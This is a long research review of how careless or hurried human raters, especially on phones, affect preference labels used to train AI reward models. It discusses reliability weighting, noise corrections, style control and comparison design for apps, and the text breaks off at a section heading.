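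Checking one number in a table is quite different from choosing between two answers, and everyone in this study had agreed to do paid work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about choices made in five seconds on a phone. It does suggest that once people are making a reasonable effort, how long they take is a poor way to tell good raters from bad ones.

### Scrolling and gaze

Logs of where people look or scroll are more direct evidence of reading than how long they take. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and estimated gaze by webcam while 59 Mechanical Turk workers asked AI models questions. The workers compared two answers side by side in about half of the tasks.

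On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They finished short answers quickly and reread them, but spent more of their time near the top of longer ones. They also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Reading habits varied widely, and some people barely read the answers at all.

The workers who remained in the dataset were probably better readers than average. Chang and colleagues flagged 39 of the original 83 workers because too little of their gaze fell on the answers or they viewed too little of the text. After checking the workers' written summaries, the researchers removed 24 people. Some of those flagged may have had poor webcams, but the researchers must also have removed some people who hardly read.

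#### Predicting the choice from behaviour

Mouse and gaze data helped predict which answer people preferred. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%, or 63% without the gaze data. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%.

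The further people read into the right-hand answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. Chang and colleagues say this is because people tend to finish answers they like, but reading further could also cause the preference. Someone who reads one answer, finds it acceptable and never looks properly at the other will usually choose the one they read. The scrolling data would predict that choice very well because it records which answer was read, even if the other was better.

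Mouse data still seems useful. The researchers trained eight small language models with DPO on preferences predicted partly from mouse movements. An AI judge scored the models' answers 0.35 points higher on a ten-point scale than before DPO. The gain was only 0.11 when they trained on the workers' own labels, and 0.12 with a reward model that saw only text. The answers also became about 11% shorter, so the improvement didn't come from rewarding length. Adding the gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates are noisy.

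#### What a phone can record

A phone has no mouse pointer, but it can log scrolling without using the camera. In Chang and colleagues' data, mouse position followed gaze closely for medium and long answers, largely because people had to scroll to read them. People also have to scroll through almost any long answer on a phone.

At 100 words a screen, a user who never scrolls past the first screen of the second answer has seen at most 100 of its 350 words, however long they wait. Scrolling to the bottom is only weak evidence that they read the answer, since it can take just a second. A better measure would combine scrolling with time. A full screen takes about 25 seconds to read, so an app could use how long each part of an answer was visible to estimate how much of it a person had time to read. The estimate would still include time the person spent looking away from the screen.

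Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used laboratory equipment to track the eyes of 24 people as they rated pairs of AI answers, and found different reading patterns for the answers people chose and those they rejected. The study is of limited use for understanding ratings on phones, because all the participants had at least a master's degree and used a 27-inch monitor.

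*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) improved the accuracy of reward models by using gaze data that another model had predicted from the text. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2%. The predicted gaze would be the same whether the rater had read both answers or neither, so this method can't detect carelessness.

### Asking the same question twice

A company can also show someone the same two answers again a few days later. The test is more informative if the answers swap sides the second time, as the table shows.

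| Rater | Same choice if the sides stay put | Same choice if the sides swap |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and has a clear preference | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Taps at random | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always taps the left-hand answer | Always | Never |
| Always picks the longer answer | Always | Always |

Repeated comparisons can therefore expose raters who tap at random or favor one position, but not raters who choose by length, because their answers stay consistent. Repeats also can't detect raters who understand the question differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can give the same answer each time.

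#### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored requests to an AI for harmfulness, also on a 100-point scale. The researchers used software to find very similar requests rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This figure can be higher than the overall 20% if a few people rated many similar pairs consistently while many others rated only one or two.

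Of the 673 observations in the PluriHarms figure, 392 came from pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other, so some of the differences in score were justified. For the three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These results come from 100 raters and only seven pairs of requests, so different requests might have produced quite different rates.

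#### The 44 identical repeats

Some people in PRISM also rated an identical answer to the same message more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average. They took them from the 136 pairs they had already classed as inconsistent, which required a difference of at least 15 points, so the sample can't show how often people change their rating of an identical answer.

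The researchers sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, including one in which a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought raters had formed a view on the spot and weighed things differently each time. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Such a reply might seem balanced one day and evasive another. The researchers attributed four cases to problems with the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

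This sorting depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They assume that nobody has a real preference about greetings, so they were bound to classify inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. But someone who moved a slider without looking would leave the same scores.

#### What happens when inconsistent raters go

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were purely random error, removing these raters should mostly make the averages more precise, without shifting them in one direction.

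The 13-point figure is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would change the overall average by only about half that.

The two groups may also differ for reasons other than inconsistency. Someone who rates almost every request between 90 and 100 can rarely be inconsistent by 15 points, so people with strict views would look more consistent even if everyone read equally carefully. Removing raters at random would presumably also flip some close verdicts. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weaker evidence that the verdicts improved. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

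They also found that raters' demographics, politics, psychological traits and behaviour explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

#### Whether inattention explains it

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone, though a simpler explanation, wouldn't account for these results. They say inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that it varies with the wording and content of the request.

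Given this argument, inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part of it. Someone can pass an attention check and then skim the next item. Skimming can also produce errors that depend on wording, because a person who glances at the reactor requests will notice "ignoring alarms" more readily than a technical phrase about suppressing shutdown mechanisms. The researchers suspect careless reading in one of the 44 cases, where someone gave a reply that merely repeated the user's message a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

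#### Choices repeated after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

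Agreement between the first and second ratings was 74% when people had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A difference in this direction makes sense, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so random answering would have produced less than 50% agreement.

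Nearly a third of these participants' choices changed, even though the questions were their own and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. If everyone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two choices will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). On that assumption, even a perfect reward model could predict only 80% of these choices, so a company shouldn't expect attentive raters to be completely consistent.

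It is hard to identify careless raters from a few repeated comparisons, because attentive people also contradict themselves. Suppose attentive raters agree with themselves 77% of the time, as in Jenke and King's surveys, and a company keeps only raters who match on at least four of five repeats. It would lose about a third of the attentive raters and keep nearly a fifth of those tapping at random. Most app users would also see fewer than five repeats.

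Repeated pairs are better suited to comparing large groups, such as people on phones and people on computers. A company could randomly assign people to use a phone or a computer and show them each pair twice, a few days apart. If choices matched 77% of the time on computers and 72% on phones, and random tapping caused the whole difference, then between about a tenth and a fifth of the choices on phones would be random. The lower figure applies if anyone might be careless on a given day, and the higher one if the same people are careless both times.

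## Weighting and filtering doubtful judgments

A company that suspects some of its preference labels are careless can delete them, give them less weight in training, or model how careless labels arise and correct for them. If raters tap at random, giving their labels less weight is usually better than deleting them, because a partly random batch still contains some information. If raters follow a cue such as length, no method works reliably unless the company also has some labels it trusts. Current evidence gives little support for the simple option of deleting every label made on a phone.

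### Deleting labels or counting them less

A reliability weight is a number that sets how much a label counts. Training multiplies each label's loss by its weight, so a label with a weight of 0.5 moves the scores half as much as one with a weight of 1, and a label with a weight of 0 has no effect.

Suppose a company has 10,000 attentive labels from computers and 10,000 labels from phones, and 40% of the phone labels are random. On close pairs, the random labels shrink the better answer's lead among phone raters to 60% of what it would be if they were all attentive. A label's value is proportional to the square of that lead, so each phone label is worth 36% as much as an attentive one. With suitable weights, the phone labels are worth about 3,600 attentive ones, and deleting them would lose that information. But if the careless 40% pick the longer answer instead of choosing at random, the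 phone labels can do more harm than good on pairs where the longer answer is worse, and deleting them could improve the reward model.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested weighting on reward models trained on 155,577 Arena votes. Their method trains a reward model, measures its loss on a smaller set of trusted preferences on science, mathematics and coding questions, and calculates how that loss would have changed if each vote had counted slightly more or less. It then raises the weights of votes that reduce the loss, lowers the weights of those that increase it, and trains again.

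Without weights, the loss on held-out trusted preferences was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every answer a 50% chance. The learned weights reduced it to 0.557. In a separate comparison, weighting reached 0.578, while the best method that deleted votes reached 0.619. When they deleted a large share of the data, some deletion methods kept mostly votes for longer answers, which could teach the reward model to treat length as a sign of quality.

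Much of this gain may have come from finding the Arena votes most relevant to science and coding, not from avoiding careless ones. A more relevant test added votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to distort the results. Weighting undid the damage from these votes in almost all cases, though a bot's votes may be easier to recognise than a hurried person's.

The method is promising for in-app comparisons because it doesn't require knowing who gave each label. Driss and colleagues also trained a simple rule to predict a vote's weight from the text of the question and answers. The rule improved reward models even when applied to new votes. The method does require trusted labels, though perhaps not many. With a fixed supply of trusted pairs, the best results came from using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. The weights also reflect the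 tastes of whoever supplied the trusted labels, including any preference for long answers.

Other methods rely on an existing reward model. *PORT* (2026) describes a filter that scores both answers in each pair and drops the pair if the scores are too close. It warns that such filters can inherit the reward model's mistakes. Such a filter could easily drop a pair of fluent answers about painkillers that differ only in the maximum dose, even though a careful label would be especially valuable for that pair.

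### Estimating each rater's reliability

When several people judge the same pairs, a company can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. Their model gives each rater a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater says "tie" when answer A is better. The method first estimates the true answer for each pair, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It then updates each rater's table based on how well their ratings matched those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

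#### An example with three raters

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal judge the same large set of pairs. They make mistakes independently, and each person's accuracy doesn't depend on which answer is better. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%.

Subtracting each pair's share of disagreements from its share of agreements gives 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cal, and 0.12 for Ben and Cal. A rater's margin is the share of judgments they get right minus the share they get wrong. If mistakes are independent, each pair's figure is the product of the two raters' margins. The square of Ana's margin is therefore 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her margin is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

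Now suppose Ana prefers the cautious painkiller answer, while Ben and Cal prefer the other one. A majority vote would side with Ben and Cal. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that the cautious answer is better are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.5

This is a probability of 60%, so Ana narrowly outvotes the other two.

The agreement rates would be the same if Ana, Ben and Cal were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, because two negative margins have the same product as two positive ones of the same size. To rule this out, the company has to assume that most raters do better than chance or check them on a few pairs with known answers.

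#### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined rater reliability with the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, called Crowd-BT, the probability that rater k prefers answer A is

P(A preferred to B) = η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A)

Here η_k is the probability that the rater's choice follows the Bradley-Terry model rather than its reverse. If η_k is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If it is 0.5, the rater's labels have no effect, and if it is 0, each label counts as a preference for the other answer. Someone who taps at random 40% of the time and otherwise chooses attentively has an η_k of 0.8.

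Usually only one person rates each in-app comparison, so there are no other votes to check that rating against. A reward model's prediction, learned from other people's labels on similar pairs, can be used instead. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 95% chance of winning, but a rater with a reliability (η) of 0.8 taps B. Ordinary training would adjust the scores with a strength of 0.95, while Crowd-BT would use 0.12. This limits the harm from a stray tap, but it also gives very little weight to a careful user who noticed a wrong dose that the reward model had missed.

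Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 judgments by 624 people about which of two documents was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. First taking a majority vote on each pair gave only about 67%.

In a simulation where the average rater was right only a third of the time, Crowd-BT put just 10.9% of pairs in the right order. When the researchers first tested each rater on five pairs with known answers, this rose to 89.7%. Most raters of AI answers could similarly be wrong on pairs where the longer answer is worse.

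#### Occasional and constant haste

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses another formula, σ(β_k(r_A − r_B)), where β_k is 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for someone who taps at random. The two formulas differ most on obvious pairs. If A leads by 4 points, an attentive rater picks it 98% of the time. Crowd-BT with an η of 0.8 predicts 79%, while the second formula with a β of 0.6 predicts 92%. With these same values, the two formulas give almost identical predictions for very close pairs. Crowd-BT better describes someone who sometimes doesn't look at all, while the second formula better describes someone who always glances but notices only large differences.

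Models that estimate each rater's reliability help most when the data are bad. Shejole and colleagues used 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older in photographs, from a dataset whose makers had already removed workers who failed easy pairs. Their model raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. When they added simulated careless and malicious workers until these made up 44% of the total, the reliability models performed much better than the ordinary model.

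### Tests on AI preferences

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses. They removed pairs that the method classed as ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They then trained language models with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, so the results don't directly test reward models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, one model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a different base model, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

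Most of the gain came from estimating reliability. The win rate was 45.4% with that step but no weights, and 42.5% with the weights alone. Much of the method amounts to deleting pairs, since the share classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Removing only the labels that raters had marked as least confident raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half of the full improvement. On a second test that corrects for answer length, this simpler approach achieved only about a fifth of the improvement.

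*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) presents a method for estimating how attentive each user is from their choices in in-app comparisons. The app shows one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more than half the time, while users who tap at random should pick it half the time.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model standing in for attentive judgment. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its original version from 63% to 67% in one setup and from 58% to 64% in another. When both answers came from the same model, this filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing the users who were actually careless would have raised it to 67%.

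The method could also misjudge real users. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will look attentive, while a careful person who likes short answers will look careless.

### Letting reliability change by session

A single score per rater can't reflect changes in that person's attention. Cai and Li suggest letting attentiveness vary between comparisons, because people may read long answers less carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues found some support for looking beyond the individual in PluriHarms, where inconsistency varied much more between types of harm than between people (estimated variances of 0.036 and 0.008).

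Crowd-BT could allow for this by giving each session its own reliability:

η = 0.5 + 0.5a

a = σ(b₀ + u_k + b₁ × phone + b₂ × rush hour + b₃ × ln(time taken / reading time))

Here a is the estimated chance that the rater judged the answers properly, and u_k is the rater's own tendency, which stays near zero until they have given many labels. "Phone" and "rush hour" are each 1 if they apply and 0 if not. The table uses invented values of 1.5, −0.3, −0.2 and 1 for the four b's, with u_k at zero.

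| Session | Chance of a proper judgment (a) | Reliability (η) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer at midday, full reading time | 82% | 0.91 |
| Phone at rush hour, full reading time | 73% | 0.87 |
| Phone at rush hour, 15 seconds for two 350-word answers | 19% | 0.59 |

A company would estimate the b's together with the reward model, finding the values that make the observed choices most likely. All users share the b's, so even someone who rates a single pair gets a weight.

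The estimates could easily mislead. People on phones ask more about health, and if health answers are harder to judge, the formula may attribute the resulting errors to the phone unless it also includes the topic. It should also account for how obvious the better answer is, because people can choose quickly when the comparison is easy. And if the reward model already favours length, people who always pick the longer answer will match its predictions and look attentive. A set of carefully judged comparisons would help to reveal this. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a formula on AI preference labels.

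### Correcting for a known error rate

Sometimes a company knows roughly what share of its labels are wrong, but not which ones. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjust the training loss for this. Their correction also works for reward models:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L(A,B) − εL(B,A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(A,B) is the ordinary loss when A is labeled as preferred to B, and ε is the share of labels that are reversed.

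Suppose A is better, the reward model gives it a 73% chance of winning, and 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2). The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label that favours A and 1.31 for one that favours B. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Since 80% of labels favour A, the average corrected loss is 0.31, the same as with clean labels.

In effect, the correction changes a win rate of w to (w − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If 40% of raters tap at random, 20% of labels are reversed (ε = 0.2), and the correction raises an observed win rate of 56% to 60%, the rate among attentive raters. But if those 40% choose by length, as in the earlier example, the better answer wins 48% of the time, and the same correction lowers that to 46.7%, further from the true 60%. The formula is valid only if every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the answers contain, and cue-driven errors depend on what the answers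 contain.

The correction also needs a good estimate of ε. If a company sets ε to 0.2 when none of its labels are wrong, the correction turns a true 60% preference into 67%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives estimates for public datasets that range from 1.4% to 47.8%. At 47.8%, dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies chance variation about 23 times, and at 50% the formula divides by zero.

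Chowdhury and colleagues found that their correction beat both ordinary DPO and label smoothing, a common alternative that makes the model less certain of every label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead learns a weight for each label. The weights clearly separated reversed labels from correct ones when 20% or 30% of the labels were wrong, but the two groups overlapped more at 40%. The method had a slightly lower win rate than the fixed correction but a better overall score.

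### Taking a cue out of the score

Style control, which LMSYS and Scale AI use to rank models, can also go inside a reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ(s_A − s_B))

Here q is a quality score, s measures a cue such as length, and γ is how much raters reward that cue. The company trains both parts but uses only q to train the assistant. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) mentions a similar design with separate scores for length and quality, but its own method corrects the scores after training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a finished reward model, adjusting for length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question.

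A style term can remove real merit along with the bias. Suppose a longer answer deserves 0.3 extra points because it is more complete, and hurried raters add another 0.2 just for its length. The labels show only the total of 0.5. If the style term absorbs all of it, the longer answer's quality score will be 0.3 too low. Without the style term, the reward model's score would be only 0.2 too high, so the correction in this example adds more error than it removes.

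Ferrara and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't separate a shared bias from real quality. Correcting for a bias that doesn't exist can also make results worse. In simulations in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adding bias terms for an unbiased AI judge reduced the share of the best items that the method found from 86% to 79%.

Position is the safest cue to remove. If the app shuffles the answers, neither side is better on average, so an overall preference for the left can't reflect quality. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) estimates a separate left-right bias for each rater.

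*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) goes further with FactorBT, a model that assumes each rater sometimes judges on merit and sometimes follows irrelevant features. The model has the same form as the earlier formula for cue-driven errors, but it estimates separate values for each rater. In Shejole and colleagues' tests on the reading-difficulty data, FactorBT was 69.5% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 70.0% for Crowd-BT.

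A company could combine the style term with estimates of each session's reliability, applying the term only to labels that look hurried. Careful sessions would then determine how much the reward model rewards length, and the style term would account for the extra preference for length in hurried ones. This would still depend on identifying the careful sessions correctly.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) weights training pairs instead of using a style term. It estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on different parts of a benchmark, then chooses weights that reduce the model's reliance on surface cues.

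### Few labels, shared habits and honest minorities

Most app users rate too few answers to get a meaningful personal weight. In Huang and colleagues' study, the raters with extremely low reliability scores were mainly people who had given few labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person to estimate consistency, but most voters in Scale AI's app had made three or fewer comparisons in total.

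Three choices are too few to tell reliably whether a user is attentive. Suppose 20% of users tap at random and the rest are attentive and choose the stronger model 74% of the time. Someone who picks the weaker model three times in a row still has a 36% chance of being attentive.

A company can avoid judging new raters harshly on a few labels by basing their initial scores on the average. If the average rater matches trusted labels 80% of the time, the company could start each new rater with 20 hypothetical labels, 16 of them matching. A new rater who then matches only one of three trusted labels scores 17/23, or 74%, instead of 33%. After so few labels, though, the score still mostly reflects the average rater's accuracy.

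Careless raters are also harder to detect when they choose between two answers than among several, because someone tapping at random agrees with a careful rater half the time. *REALM* (2026), which estimates each rater's expertise while training a model, only weakly separated good raters from near-random ones on two-option tasks.

Raters who share a bias can look reliable because they agree with each other. Suppose Ben and Cal always choose the longer answer, which is better in half of the pairs. They always agree, while Ana, who is still right 90% of the time, agrees with each of them only half the time. The earlier calculation now gives Ben and Cal perfect scores and scores Ana as if she were guessing.

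An honest, careful person who prefers short answers will often disagree with the majority, so Crowd-BT could give them an η below 0.5 and treat their votes for shorter answers as votes for longer ones. Keeping η at 0.5 or above prevents this reversal, but their labels may still have almost no weight.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers didn't filter raters by agreement in their 2022 work, though they banned a few whose data was very poor. OpenAI's researchers did filter for agreement that year. Self-consistency is probably a fairer test than agreement with others, because people with unusual tastes can still be consistent. But this test can also affect results, since removing inconsistent raters changed some of the harm verdicts in PluriHarms.

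### Whether to discard phone labels

The best argument for discarding phone labels is simplicity. A company with plenty of labels from computers may not need the others, and without them it wouldn't have to estimate anyone's reliability. If its app doesn't record scrolling or time spent, it may have no good way to tell which phone users read the long answers.

But if the survey evidence carries over to AI ratings, discarding phone labels would lose many careful judgments and keep careless ones from computers. It would also change the mix of topics. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that health makes up 70% of phone ratings and 20% of computer ratings, and that each device supplies half of the labels. Discarding the phone labels would reduce health's share of all labels from 45% to 20%.

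Excluding phone ratings is also unfair to people who have only a phone, because they lose any say, while people who also own a computer can still rate answers there. People who rely on phones tend to be poorer, and in many countries a phone is the main way to get online. They may also want different things from an assistant, such as answers that are easy to read on a small screen.

Keeping every phone label can also be unfair to phone users. If training on careless ratings makes the assistant's health answers worse, people who ask it health questions on their phones will suffer most.

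Weighting labels is gentler than deleting them, but it can have a similar effect. If phone labels have an average weight of 0.6 and computer labels 0.9, the average phone label has a third less influence. The company could multiply the phone weights by 1.5 to restore the balance, but this would also amplify random error and any cue that hurried phone users all rely on.

It seems better to judge each comparison by how long the person took and how much of each answer they saw, using the same rule on every device. That would also catch people who rush on a computer. If the device still helps predict careless labels after accounting for time, scrolling and topic, the case for including it is stronger.

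A company could test how discarding phone labels affects phone-only users by training one reward model with those labels and one without. It could then ask phone-only users to judge responses to their own questions, with enough time to read carefully, and compare both models with those judgments. If the model trained without phone labels matched the judgments better, discarding the labels would be much easier to defend.

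## Designing comparisons that suit a phone

Companies would need to weight and filter ratings less if they asked phone users only for judgments that people can make well in a few seconds. Studies of small tasks on phones suggest that people do quick, clear tasks well and vague ones badly. Comparing two long answers is slow and often vague, but a company can change the layout, the question or the timing.

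### What people can judge in a few seconds

*CrowdCafe* (Kucherbaev, Daniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a website where 52 people did small jobs on their phones in exchange for coffee at a university bar in Trento, Italy. The researchers intended it for idle moments such as bus rides, and 13% of the responses with a known location came from a bus. In one task, people added three tags to Instagram photos. They followed the instructions in 737 of 791 cases, which the paper reports as 93.17% quality. That figure measures compliance rather than accuracy, although the researchers also judged all the tags relevant.

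Vaguer questions produced poor results. People disagreed about whether a photo represented Trento, perhaps because some accepted only famous buildings while others accepted anything they thought was taken there. A button also didn't work properly in some browsers. In another task, people read a short text and said whether it supported a stated relationship between two nouns. Agreement was very low, which the researchers blame on unclear instructions and on some workers answering at random. "Which response do you prefer?" seems closer to these questions than to a request for three tags, since people can also interpret "prefer" in different ways.

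In *TruEyes*, Sudar, Froehlich and Alt (2022) came closer to testing an in-app comparison by interrupting people who were doing something else. They randomly assigned paid workers to label pictures in a web browser or to play a phone game that sometimes paused for labeling. Each picture came with a question such as "Does this image contain a Dog?" and buttons for yes, no and not sure. The median worker in the browser group got 82% right. The median was 80% among players who could label pictures for bonus points, and 84% among players who had to label them before continuing. Players took three or four seconds per picture, compared with about six in the browser group.

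The interruptions did no detectable harm, but the players were paid participants who knew they were in a study, and people in the browser group could have been on phones too. Sudar and colleagues doubt that app users would be reliable on tasks that need longer periods of undivided attention.

Even faster comparisons are possible. In *Twitch Crowdsourcing*, Vaish, Wyngarden and colleagues (2014) replaced the unlock screen on 82 people's phones with tiny tasks. Choosing the better of two photos took a median of 1.6 seconds, barely longer than an ordinary unlock. Checking a fact against a short sentence took between two and three seconds. The study measured speed and mental effort but not accuracy, so it doesn't show how well people make such quick comparisons.

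In all these tasks except the tagging, people could take in most of what they needed at a glance. In *Mobilizing Crowdwork*, Dutta, Linder and colleagues (2022) list features that make paid online tasks suitable for phones, including little scrolling, taps instead of typing, and a completion time of 15 seconds or less. Of the 261 Mechanical Turk tasks they assessed, only 8.8% were that fast, and 81.2% contained too much material. At an average reading speed, 15 seconds is enough to read two 30-word answers but far too little for two long ones.

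Workers dislike using phones for this sort of work. For *Exploring Crowdworkers’ Perceptions, Current Practices, and Desired Practices Regarding Using Non-Workstation Devices*, Dutta, Ruoti and colleagues (2024) surveyed 148 Mechanical Turk workers, who rated phones 2.9 out of 5 for completing work and desktop or laptop computers 4.9. The main reason was that phones lack the tools workers use to find and claim jobs, which someone chatting with an assistant doesn't need. The next reasons were poor layouts, small screens and awkward typing, which also affect people chatting with an assistant.

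Researchers seem to have tested only one of the following design changes on AI preference labels, and they tested it on computers. The evidence for the others comes from surveys and other kinds of rating work, and some have hardly any evidence.

### Full-width answers, one at a time

Side-by-side answers work on a wide monitor but become very narrow columns on a phone. This layout doesn't save scrolling, because each column holds only about half as many words per screen as a full-width answer.

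In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, David Young complains that ChatGPT on his iPad cut off a few characters at both edges of each answer in a comparison, so he had to keep scrolling sideways to read them. When short of time, he often skipped the comparison or picked an answer at random. He suggests letting users expand each answer to the full width of the screen. His account is an example of how someone who wants to help can end up giving a random label, but one user's complaint can't establish how common the problem is, and ChatGPT may lay out comparisons differently on phones.

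The closest evidence comes from surveys, where phone users failed attention checks more often when they had to use a layout designed for computers. That supports using the full width of the screen for text, but not necessarily showing the answers one at a time. The main drawback of showing one answer at a time is that people have to remember the first while reading the second.

*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) describes a way around this for charts. Ten volunteers rated two charts in turn, then saw both together before choosing. They spent an average of 148 seconds on each pair, twice the length of a median phone session. A phone app could instead let people switch between the answers with one tap, ideally keeping matching passages, such as the two painkiller doses, in the same place on the screen.

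The app could also keep the choice buttons inactive until the user has opened both answers. This would stop people from choosing the first answer without seeing the second, but someone in a hurry would still flick past the second without reading it.

### Random order

Whichever layout a company uses, it should randomize which answer comes first, so that people who always tap the first one don't favour either model. Shuffling is easy, but it doesn't show which answer these people would have preferred if they had read both.

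If the app records the order of the answers, the company can also use that record to compare layouts. Suppose the first answer wins 55% of the time when answers appear one after the other and 51% when they appear side by side. If the excess over 50% comes entirely from people who tap the first answer without reading, they make up about 10% of raters with the one-after-the-other layout and 2% with the side-by-side layout.

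### A way to decline

Raters who have no preference, or no time, can say so only if the app gives them that option. People do use a tie option when they have one. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), two annotators compared 150 pairs of AI answers and called 10% and 11% of them ties.

Some researchers deliberately leave this option out. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people compared designs for phone screens on a four-point scale with no neutral position, because the researchers wanted every rating to favour one side. This makes sense if people have slight preferences that they would otherwise not bother to report, but less sense if they haven't read either answer.

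How much a skip button helps depends on what hurried people would do without one. Suppose 80 of 100 people read both answers and pick the better one 75% of the time, and the other 20 don't read. Suppose also that 15 of those 20 would use a skip button, along with 10 careful people who find the choice difficult.

| What people who don't read would do | Better answer wins, no skip button (100 labels) | Better answer wins, with skip button (75 labels) |
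|---|---|---|
| Tap at random | 70% | 73% |
| Follow length, picking the better answer 30% of the time | 66% | 72% |

In the first case, the 75 labels are worth about as much as the original 100, so the skip button makes little difference to training. In the second, they are worth roughly 50% more than the original 100. A skip button is therefore most useful when hurried people follow a misleading cue.

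Letting people express doubt might help careful raters too. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that annotators agreed more and tired less when they could record uncertainty instead of being forced to choose. But they recorded it with three sliders, and small sliders are hard to use on a phone, where a button would be easier.

Ideally, raters would have separate buttons for "about the same", "can't tell" and "not now". The first suggests that the two answers deserve similar scores, while the other two give almost no information about the answers. But three extra buttons give a hurried person more to read. A reasonable compromise might be one button for a tie and a small "Skip" link.

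It seems unwise to make text comparisons hard to skip. Vaish and colleagues put the exit in a menu so that answering was usually quicker than leaving. Even though most tasks took less than two seconds, only about half of the 16 users who answered a follow-up survey said they never felt the need for a skip button.

### Less to read

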